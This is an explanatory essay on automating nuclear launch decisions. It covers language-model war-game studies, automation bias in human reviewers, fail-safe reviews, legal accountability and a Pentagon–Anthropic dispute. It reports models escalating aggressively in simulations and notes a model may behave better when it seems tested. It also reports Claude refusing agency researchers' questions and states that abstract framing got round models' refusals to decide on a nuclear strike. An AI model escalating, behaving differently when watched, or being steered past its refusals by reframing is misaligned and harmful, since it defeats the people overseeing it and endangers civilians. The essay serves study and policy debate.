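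Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues, as quoted by Touchent, wrote more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that they changed a good deal with the scenario.

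Later researchers tested newer models and improved the study designs. Payne added long games in which models could build a reputation, and Jensen and colleagues added real countries and systematic repetition. But neither these studies nor Touchent's had people play the same games or answer the same questions. Jensen and colleagues explain that a fair comparison would need many experts because they disagree so much.

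Without a human comparison, it is impossible to say that models are more dangerous than people in these scenarios. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but hardly any leader has faced the situations that Payne describes, and he accepts that the taboo on nuclear use might break under enough pressure. Human players are also an imperfect basis for comparison because, as League and Dawson note, war games push people towards action in a way that real life does not.

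Panda and Reddie object to treating these experiments as war games, because a war game is meant to show how people think under pressure and a game between models shows only how models behave. This is a good reason not to use the results to predict what a president would do. The objection does not apply to using them to judge a machine that might replace the president, since a government would then need to know how the model behaves.

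### Do models keep to limits?

When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer. All nine models took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Such refusals depend on the model identifying what it is being asked to do, so an operator could accidentally prevent them by describing the task in abstract terms.

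The models kept to some limits more consistently. Claude never chose all-out nuclear war in the 14 times it played a leader in Payne's tournament, although that is too few to rule out its doing so almost 20 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 tried to spare cities even in its most extreme moves.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The raters would probably have marked down aggressive answers. He thinks this training raises the threshold for escalation without ruling it out, and that looming defeat can still lead a model to escalate. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training.

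None of these limits was an order, and the three experiments were not designed to test whether a model would obey an explicit instruction never to use nuclear weapons. They therefore provide little evidence about that kind of obedience.

### Could engineers train or constrain the system?

Supporters of automation can fairly object that these were general-purpose chatbots playing a game, and that no military would connect one to its missiles. Jensen and colleagues agree that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version, and recommend testing each system separately. More training on examples of restraint might also help. Panda and Reddie want strategists to write more about de-escalation, partly so that future models can learn from it.

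Someone has to decide what the training should reward. The benchmark does not specify correct answers, because experts do not agree on the right response to a nuclear crisis. Rewarding restraint in general would also defeat the purpose of a launch system. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's opponents came to predict that it would hold back, and they took its territory. A model trained to be more restrained overall might fail to respond to a real attack and still launch on some false alarms.

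Engineers could instead put the limit outside the model. If a separate program accepts only non-nuclear orders, the model cannot launch nuclear weapons, whatever its training or reasoning. This is a much stronger safeguard for a system that gives advice or controls conventional forces, but it is no use for a system whose job is to launch nuclear weapons. The separate program would have to permit a launch under certain conditions, and if the model judges whether those conditions hold, it is again deciding whether to launch.

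### Playing a part

The models in these experiments were playing a role, and the instructions in Touchent's experiment described the task as an academic simulation. A model might launch more readily in a game because the aim is to win. It might also behave better in an apparent test than in real use. The results cannot show which effect is larger. Tong Zhao, a security scholar whom Jacobs quotes, adds that models may not understand "stakes" as people do.

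A model's choice may also depend on what it is told about the stakes. In Touchent's English runs with Alpha already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning mentioned matters such as civilians or genocide, and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This does not prove that the moral language caused the restraint, since the model produced both together. The prompt did not mention the victims, whereas an American president would hear an estimate of civilian deaths before deciding. A fairer test would give the model the same briefing.

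A better test would give the model reason to doubt its briefing. In Touchent's game, Beta's weakness was a given, and Payne's first-strike scenario presented the enemy's preparations as credible intelligence. In the real alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers had to work out whether there was an attack. A model could show restraint in all of these games and still launch on a false alarm if it accepted the warning as true.

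## Does a person in the loop make a real difference?

The usual safeguard against a machine mistaking a false alarm for an attack is to require a person to approve any launch. This helps only if the person sometimes refuses, and does so when the alarm is false.

Suppose a warning system gives 100 false alarms over many years and recommends a launch each time. A reviewer who judges every alarm independently stops 90 of them. If the same reviewer defers to the machine 80 percent of the time, they approve 80 alarms without really checking. They stop 90 percent of the other 20, which is 18. The remaining 82 lead to a launch, each with a person's approval.

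A reviewer who defers to the system in a share D of cases, and catches a share s of the false alarms they judge themselves, stops s × (1 − D) of all false alarms.

| How often the reviewer defers | Stopped out of 100, if they catch 90% of those they judge | Stopped out of 100, if they catch 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | 99 |
| 20% of the time | 72 | 79 |
| 40% of the time | 54 | 59 |
| 80% of the time | 18 | 20 |

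Better skills hardly help a reviewer who defers 80 percent of the time, but halving the deference triples the number of alarms stopped. Adding a second reviewer with the same habits may not help much. Together they stop about 33 alarms if each defers at random, but only about 20 if the same convincing alarms make both of them defer.

Deferring has one benefit, which is that an independent reviewer might reject some real warnings too, but real warnings are very rare.

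### How often do people follow bad advice?

The 80 percent figure is invented. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied what makes people defer by testing 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their wing and tail shapes. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

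In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge of AI know enough to trust it but not enough to recognise its limits. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about it correctly.

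The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. More AI background also seems to have helped people use the advice well. Among those who had done poorly in practice, accuracy in using the advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. Being good at the task also made people less willing to switch. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who had got every practice round wrong.

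Military training might make people more or less deferential. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 52% | 77% |
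| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18% | 8% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets also changed their answers more often for a well-tested adviser (8.5 percent of the time) than for one still in training (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The young public hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing.

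The rejection rates may be misleadingly high. The number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that some "rejections" came from people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

Neither study found deference anywhere near 80 percent, which is encouraging. The cadets' result is some evidence that training helps, although the two surveys were three years apart and the cadets were volunteers with no experience of command. The study tested only whether people acted on bad advice, but automation bias can also make someone miss a danger because the machine gave no alert.

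The task was also easier in one way than judging a nuclear alarm, because participants could see the aircraft and gave their own answer before hearing the machine's. A president who learns of an attack from a software-generated rating has no earlier opinion to compare it with.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People might therefore review a warning system least carefully when it has a perfect record, because they would have had no practice at catching its mistakes.

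### Why a nuclear alarm would be harder to review

A president with seven minutes to decide cannot investigate how software reached its conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that automation bias can turn the person making the final decision into an observer of the machine's decisions.

More time would do little to help a reviewer who has no independent evidence. In September 2026 CNN reported that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that this belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI. Military planes were in the air before anyone discovered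 the error, and one of CNN's sources thought it had "almost started a war".

People were involved at every stage, from the analyst to the aircrews, but those who relied on the report had no obvious way to know it was wrong. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to explain where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what is behind it. Someone did catch the error, and the boarding operation took long enough to prepare that the correction still mattered, but a launch on warning might not leave enough time for that.

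Leaders may not know that AI has influenced what they see. Shanahan worries about the use of AI in systems adjacent to nuclear command, such as surveillance sensors and the software that plans conventional operations. For example, an analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports about troop movements. If the summary later affected how a warning officer interpreted a radar track, nobody in the launch conference would have any reason to ask about the chatbot.

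Military training can also reward compliance. Launch crews practise carrying out valid orders quickly, and an officer who questions a correct warning may cost the country its missiles. Petrov said later that if he had passed the 1983 warning up the chain of command, "nobody would have said a word against it", according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*

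Reviewers sometimes defer to a system as a matter of policy. Keating relays reports that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think that early claims that reviewers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected how much confidence its commanders required. If so, teaching individual reviewers about automation bias would not have changed much, because their superiors had already decided how much error to accept.

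Finally, software may write the options that a person chooses from. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, expects commanders under pressure to receive menus of responses that leave out more creative solutions. For example, a menu of three nuclear strikes might omit a call to the enemy's leader. The president could still think of calling, but without help and under time pressure.

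Militaries have good reasons to want such menus. In late 2025, the US Air Force tested AI tools from half a dozen companies against American, Canadian and British personnel on hypothetical problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship (Breaking Defense, 2026). At least one tool produced more options than the people did, faster and with fewer errors.

Language models did less well in trials at the US Army War College. According to Military Strategy Magazine, they could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember information over long periods. Newer models may do better, but these skills are needed to work out which forces can reach a target and when.

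Automation can also reduce the number of people who might notice a missing option. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a staff-college experiment that compared a team of 14 students with two students using AI agents. If two officers with AI agents can do the work of 14, an army will be tempted to cut its planning staff.

### Are people overrated?

The strongest critics of human control accept all this and conclude that governments should rely on people less. Writing about battlefield weapons in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argues that putting people under time pressure, with too much information and lives at stake, is "very far from meaningful human control".

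One of her examples is from 1994, when American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighter pilots did not know. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

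She also describes the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the people who reviewed the target did not notice. The error happened well before the pilot released the bomb, so a person in the cockpit did not protect against it.

Cummings would replace human control with certification. People would decide in advance which targets were legitimate and under what conditions. Manufacturers and the military would then have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon could identify those targets better than people in similar circumstances. She thinks that if a weapon ever met this standard, there would be an obligation to use it.

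In the United States, the president alone makes the final decision to launch nuclear weapons, and can order a launch even when there has been no alarm. A president may be ill, drunk, frightened or badly informed. Keeping a person in the loop therefore protects against mistakes by the machine but not by that person.

The critics are right that a human decision is not necessarily a good one. But a president's sole authority to order a launch is mainly a reason to require a second official's agreement. An automatic launcher would not restrain a reckless president unless it could also veto the president's orders, which its supporters have not proposed.

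Certification is harder to defend for nuclear launch than for a missile aimed at a bridge. Cummings admits that nobody has solved the problem of certifying autonomous systems, and that engineers do not know how to predict when image-recognition software will make a mistake. She considered human control critical in uncertain and changing situations, at least with the technology of 2019. She thinks machines already handle fixed targets well, and an enemy missile silo is a fixed target, but the difficulty in a nuclear alarm is determining whether an attack is happening at all.

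People can also doubt a signal because it fits no plan they can imagine, as Petrov did when the computers showed only five missiles. Engineers could now write a rule about small attacks, but the next alarm may be strange in some other way. A person can notice that something makes no sense before anyone has written a rule for it, and can look for an explanation outside the warning system.

This kind of doubt can be wrong, but for a country whose forces can still retaliate later, doubting a real attack is less dangerous than acting on a false alarm. The ability to doubt is therefore more valuable in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons than in defending a ship against an incoming missile, where a few seconds' hesitation could be fatal.

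The Air Force result is compatible with this. It suggests that software can help a staff draft options, at least if someone picks the right tool. The experiment involved no nuclear decisions, so it provides little evidence on whether software should choose among those options.

### What real judgement needs

A reviewer needs enough time to ask a question and hear the answer, and how long that takes depends on the question. Checking whether a second radar detects the missiles might take a minute, while discovering that a training tape is in the wrong computer could take half an hour.

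The reviewer also needs a second source of evidence that does not pass through the same software. Two satellites feeding one model count as a single source if the fault is in the model. The reviewer has to know the system's limits, including which kinds of alarm it has got wrong before and what data it has never been given. An accuracy figure of 99 percent is not enough, because the reviewer needs to know whether this alarm resembles the other 1 percent.

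The person in the loop must have a real power to refuse. An officer who would lose their career for a wrong refusal, but face no penalty for a wrong approval, has a strong reason to approve. Rules could protect officers who report honest doubts, even when those doubts prove mistaken.

The last condition is a default of not launching, which should hold if the reviewer is unsure or communications fail. In a system that launches unless someone stops it, any delay has the same effect as approval. The safer default makes a decapitation strike more tempting to an adversary, but governments can reduce that temptation by protecting more leaders and command posts.

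These conditions also have to hold well before the final approval, because a president with seven minutes to decide cannot correct mistakes that analysts and engineers made over several years. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence* recommends that humans have influence throughout the making and carrying out of a decision, instead of concentrating authority at one point.

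### What would it take to secure them?

Giving leaders more time is the most direct remedy for rushed approval. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would barely weaken the United States' deterrent, because its submarines could still retaliate later, but it would weaken the deterrent of a state that relied on missiles in silos. More time would not solve the problem of a president who sees only one source of information.

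Separate sensors and separate displays address that problem. Warning officers could record their own judgement from the sensor data before seeing the AI's rating, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. This might leave the president a minute less to decide, and it would require enough trained people to read the data without help. Adding separate sensors, such as new satellites and radars, would cost far more. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* advises militaries to preserve the skills staff need to challenge a machine's output and to carry on when systems fail. Those skills will fade if the software does all the routine work.

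Another approach is to limit what AI does. Shanahan would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, so that the president's advisers know which claims to question. Disclosure takes little effort, but people may stop noticing a label that appears on every document. He also wants thorough studies, including tests by teams that try to make the systems fail, and would accept bans where the combined risks are too great.

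A ban on AI in early warning or in drafting military options would protect the president from its errors, but also give up its benefits. Better software might have filtered out some past false alarms before they reached anyone, and it might suggest a less destructive response that a tired planner would miss. The case for a ban is probably stronger for drafting options, where nobody can easily measure what the software has left out, than for removing noise from satellite images.

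Kimball also proposes automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. These could stop a machine from acting on its own, but they would not stop a president who approved the same action after reading a misleading assessment.

Governments could also test the reviewers, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes. Its memo recommends that STRATCOM and the Pentagon's digital and AI office carry out the assessments, and that AI specialists join the council that oversees American nuclear weapons programmes. STRATCOM understands the system best, but it would be judging its own equipment, so outside assessors would also need to take part.

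Such tests could include false recommendations to measure how often officers defer to them. The result would replace the invented 80 percent. The officers would probably know they were in an exercise, which might make them more suspicious than usual. Engineers would also have to keep the exercise data separate from the live warning system, as the 1979 alarm showed.

A fail-safe review independently examines the whole system for ways that nuclear weapons and related equipment could be used by accident or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that reviewers must now question the old assumptions that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. It warns that leaders may rely on AI assessments simply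 to keep up with a faster crisis, which human approval at the end would not prevent.

Congress required such a review in 2022, and the reviewers finished it in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. Other states could do the same without a treaty, because each can review its own weapons without negotiating with anyone, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* describes workshops on the idea with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain.

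Such reviews are therefore diplomatically easy, but outsiders have to take the results largely on trust, because a full report would reveal the system's weaknesses to enemies. Reviews also go out of date. One that ended in 2024 cannot have examined software installed in 2026. Kimball would add independent audits and regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations. These would give other states more information, which would also make militaries less willing to accept them.

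In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that governments set a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch, for instance 1 in 10 million a year. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power, where American regulators in 1986 set a target of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Such a target leaves engineers free to choose how to meet it. The regulator illustrates this with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

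To check a command system against the limit, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram of the ways in which an error could pass each safeguard. Suppose software produces a false attack report once every ten years. An automatic check misses 1 in 100 of these, the warning officers miss 1 in 10 of those that reach them, and the president misses 1 in 10 of the rest. The risk of a mistaken launch is

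1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 a year

This is already a hundred times the proposed limit. If the officers and the president each defer 80 percent of the time, as in the first example, each misses 82 percent of the errors instead of 10 percent, and the risk rises to about 1 in 1,500 a year. The actual risk may be higher, because a president is more likely to believe a report that the officers have already approved.

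The calculation makes deference to the machine visible, which a promise to keep a person in the loop does not. It also shows where an improvement would help most. But someone has to supply the numbers, and Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods are weakest at estimating risks from people and organisations. They would therefore keep several layers of safeguards that are unlikely to fail together, whatever the result.

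Saltini and Pan go too far in saying that, without a numerical limit, commitments to human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety". A rule that a person must approve a launch at least prevents a machine from launching by itself, and it does not depend on anyone's estimates. A limit of 1 in 10 million could also create an illusion of safety if governments relied on guesses about how a president would behave to claim they had met it. Saltini and Pan accept that the risk may prove impossible to quantify with confidence, or that even the lowest achievable figure may be too high. In either case, the remaining options are to take AI out of the riskiest parts of the system or to stop planning for launches that leave only minutes to decide.

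## Who is accountable when no person decided to attack?

If a president orders a launch because of a false alarm, it is clear who gave the order. But if an automatic system misreads its sensors and fires, several people contributed to the disaster and none of them decided to attack that day. The engineers never meant the system to attack a peaceful country, the general who recommended it had seen years of good test results, and the president who switched it on hoped to prevent a war.

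Some philosophers think that when no person decided to attack, there is a responsibility gap: it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm. If they are right, a state that automated the launch decision would also have no one who could fairly be held accountable for it.

### Why nobody seems to be the right person to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Normally, the operator is to blame for an accident if they ignored the manual, and the manufacturer is to blame if the machine did not work as the manual said. Both judgements assume that somebody could control the machine, or at least predict what it would do. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so eventually neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour. Matthias argued that society would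 have to give up such machines or accept that nobody was responsible for some of what they did.

Engineers could freeze a launch system's settings after training so that it would not keep learning in use. The version they tested would then be the one the military installed. But they might still be unable to predict how the system would respond to an alarm unlike any in its training data.

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thought a war could be just only if someone could be held responsible for the deaths, and he considered whether that could be the programmer, the commander or the machine itself.

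Cantrell (2021), in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that Sparrow thought it fair to blame the programmers only if they had been negligent. They may have warned the military about the system's limits, and an autonomous system can behave in ways they could not foresee. The commander chose to use the weapon and knew there was a risk, but the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the commander's orders determine whom it kills. And it makes no sense to punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame. He concluded that using the weapons would be unethical.

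### Is there really a gap?

One answer is that people are responsible for deploying the system, even if they could not predict exactly what it would do. Not knowing which child a dangerous dog will bite does not excuse an owner who lets it loose in a park. Likewise, anyone who switches on an automatic launcher knows that it might launch by mistake.

Sparrow could reply that this makes the leader responsible for taking a risk, not for millions of deaths. But the risk alone can be serious. In the starting case of the decision test, automation could raise the annual chance of a mistaken launch by up to 1 in 20,000. If a launch would kill ten million people, that is an average of 500 deaths a year. A leader who imposes such a risk on another country should have to justify it even if the system never fires.

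Another answer is that several people can share the blame. The engineers might be responsible for a fault they knew about, the general for recommending the system despite gaps in the tests, and the president for switching it on. But when hundreds of people have worked on a system, each can blame the others. A government can reduce this problem by naming one person to sign for each stage.

Cantrell thinks the responsibility argument supports regulating autonomous weapons under existing law but does not justify banning them. If a commander programs a weapon to kill unarmed civilians, the commander is clearly to blame. Blame is harder to assign when nobody can trace the killing back to an order. Cantrell quotes Bonnie Docherty, who supports a ban and thinks it would be neither fair nor legally workable to hold the commander or operator responsible in such cases.

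Even when no person decided to attack, people may still blame someone. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if the operator had little control. This can protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver.

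The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 would have been easy to blame, although they acted on the computer's mistake. An officer who confirmed a machine's false warning of a nuclear attack could be in the same position. A government might even keep a person in the loop mainly to have someone to blame, while those who designed the system and set the deadline for the decision escaped scrutiny.

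### Criminal responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, deals with crimes by people under a superior's command. A military commander can be guilty of these crimes if the following conditions hold:

- The commander had effective control over the forces, and the crimes resulted from a failure to control them properly.
- The commander knew that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances.
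- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, or to report them for investigation and prosecution.

The knowledge requirement is harder to meet for civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A president might fall under either standard, since the military standard also covers anyone "effectively acting as a military commander".

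The article is hard to apply to an automatic launcher. A crime requires a state of mind, which the law does not recognise in a machine, so there may be no crime by a subordinate for which the commander could be held responsible. Even if a court treated the machine as a subordinate, a commander who knew that software can fail would not necessarily have known that it was about to launch. A prosecutor would have a better case if the commander had read a report of a specific fault and left the system on.

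Prosecutors could instead charge the leader directly with a war crime, but this normally requires proof of intent and knowledge. The court's judges have read that requirement as excluding recklessness, so taking a grave risk might not be enough for a conviction.

The choice of target could matter more than the false alarm. A leader who programmed the system to destroy a city in order to kill its inhabitants intended those deaths whether or not the alarm was real. But a leader who aimed the system at missile silos could say they had only meant to respond to an attack.

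The court also has limited reach. Only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, Britain and France, have joined it, and France declared on joining that the war-crimes provisions did not cover nuclear weapons. The court can try people from other states for crimes committed on a member's territory, but someone would have to arrest them first.

### The responsibility of the state

The accountability gap is much smaller for the state itself. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their instructions. A government could not escape responsibility for a launch by saying that nobody ordered it, because its own forces installed and operated the machine.

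This kind of responsibility leads mainly to an apology and compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner, without admitting legal liability. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan, and later dismissed three air force officers. Both outcomes depended on two working governments that wanted to contain the damage, and no government could compensate for the destruction of a country.

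### Duties that depend on the circumstances

The law of armed conflict also requires attackers to judge each attack. Distinction requires them to aim only at military targets. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful.

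A response that a president chose months earlier may no longer meet these requirements. Suppose the stored plan is to hit silos near a town. If the enemy has already fired the missiles in them, destroying the silos brings little military advantage, and the same number of civilian deaths may now be excessive. Software might detect which silos were empty, but somebody would still have to decide how many deaths were acceptable for destroying a half-empty missile field, and that depends on what the war is about by then.

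Human control often falls short of this standard too. A president with seven minutes to choose a prepared option relies on assessments that planners and lawyers made beforehand. Automation would therefore remove less legal judgement than it might seem to, but it would remove the last chance to cancel the attack.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Supporters of an automatic launcher have that case in mind, but a mistaken launch would fall outside it because nobody would have attacked the state.

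### Accountability before a launch

After a nuclear war, there may be no court to try anyone, and the defendants and witnesses may be dead. The threat of a trial is also unlikely to influence leaders who expect to die in the war. Any accountability for a launch system therefore has to be for what people do before it launches.

Other dangerous industries already work this way. A company that runs a nuclear reactor without a licence, or falsifies a safety test, can face penalties even if no radiation escapes. A government could apply the same approach to the people responsible for a launch system.

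| Role | What the person decides | What they could answer for in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | How the system recognises an attack, and how sure it must be | Hiding a known fault or making an untested change |
| Tester | Whether the evidence supports the claimed error rate | Certifying more than the tests showed |
| Approving official | Whether the benefit to deterrence justifies the risk | Approving the system without considering the test results |
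| Leader | When to switch it on, and which responses to allow | Activating it outside the approved conditions, or leaving it on after a serious fault |

This avoids much of the dispute over the responsibility gap. Proof that an engineer hid a fault is enough, even if nobody can show that the engineer foresaw a particular launch. It also spares the last officer in the chain from blame, unless that officer broke a rule.

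Penalizing honest mistakes would be a bad idea because it would give people a reason to hide their mistakes. Secrecy is a harder problem. The test results would have to stay secret, so most of this work would fall to cleared inspectors and closed committees of the legislature. They would need to be independent enough to tell a president that the system was not ready.

### Is switching it on a decision to go to war?

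An order to activate the system could lead to a nuclear war months later without anyone making another decision. In the United States, this raises a constitutional question because Congress has the power to declare war, but the president commands the armed forces and can repel an attack without waiting for a vote.

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, tried to get the courts to consider a similar question in the 1980s. He sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and asked for a declaration that launch on warning was unconstitutional. He argued that a launch based on an electronic warning could start a war before Congress had declared one, and that relying on computers unconstitutionally delegated the president's power to a machine.

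His first suit reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in July 1985. In the hearing, recorded in *Clifford Johnson, Plaintiff-Appellant v. Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-Appellee* (1985), one of the judges stated the theory most clearly. If a computer would decide whether to strike, then putting the system into operation was itself "a decision to engage in nuclear combat". The president would effectively have declared war without Congress.

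The government's lawyer, John Penrose, replied that Congress would have approved any such system by paying for it. A judge objected that paying for something did not count as approving it. Penrose also said that a missile launched from a submarine near Washington might land in three minutes, and that under Johnson's theory the Constitution would stop the government from preparing a response.

The judges also had doubts about Johnson's side. One asked whether the president would have needed to convene Congress before sending fighters against foreign bombers at Pearl Harbor. Penrose said no. Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, conceded that approval by Congress would answer the first objection. The second would remain, because the president's discretion would still have passed to a computer.

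The court never ruled on these arguments. In November 1985 it rejected the suit because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). The lower court had dismissed the case on the ground that it raised political issues that judges were not competent to decide.

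Johnson tried again and lost in 1988. In *Clifford J. Johnson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger*, Judge Beezer (1988) explained that Johnson lacked standing, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff must show a real injury that the defendant caused and that a court could probably remedy. Beezer found Johnson's claim that computer errors made nuclear war more likely too speculative, and said that everyone else faced the same danger. Johnson's expertise in computers gave him an interest in the problem but not a personal stake. Beezer thought such complaints were for the elected branches, and left open whether the issue was a political question.

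In another case that year, the same court let people sue over a nuclear communications network, though it did not let Johnson sue over the risk of nuclear war. The plaintiffs in the Environmental Law Reporter's *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988) could point to local harm because they lived near the network's radio towers or used the land around them. But the court held that the Air Force did not have to study the environmental effects of nuclear war before building the towers.

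The Pearl Harbor comparison suggests that a president could activate a system that responded only to a nuclear attack on the United States. It is less convincing if the system would also respond to an attack on an ally or a conventional operation, where Congress might want to stay out of the war. The comparison also assumes a real attack, but if the system responded to a false alarm, the United States would be the attacker.

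How long the order lasts matters too. A president who switches the system on for six hours during a crisis will probably still be following events. An order that stays in force for years could start a war under a successor who never agreed to it. At the least, each new president should have to renew it.

Congress could also authorise automatic operation in advance, with limits on the trigger and an expiry date. The vote would happen in peacetime, so supporters of the system could not easily object that it would take too long. The threat can deter only an enemy that knows about it, so secrecy would also be a weak objection, at least to a vote on whether to have the system. A vote would make elected representatives answerable for accepting the risk, though it would not make the system safe.

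### What does the supplier owe?

A company that builds such a system may know more about its weaknesses than the officers who use it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went to court after disagreeing over how much say a supplier should have. The same question arises for nuclear launch, although their dispute was not about it.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the company's chief executive accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said that current AI was not reliable enough for them and offered to help the Pentagon improve it.

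The government holds that a private company should not be able to restrict lawful military action. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a company may refuse government business, but that if a supplier keeps control over how the military uses an essential system, the military faces serious uncertainty.

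After the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts. The company challenged both designations, and the courts reached opposite results.

On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked one of them. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but found that it had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. MeriTalk quotes her finding that Claude was "no riskier" to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

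On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. At one agency, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic had said that one possible operation would breach its terms. The majority held that this law did not require hostile intent by the company, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

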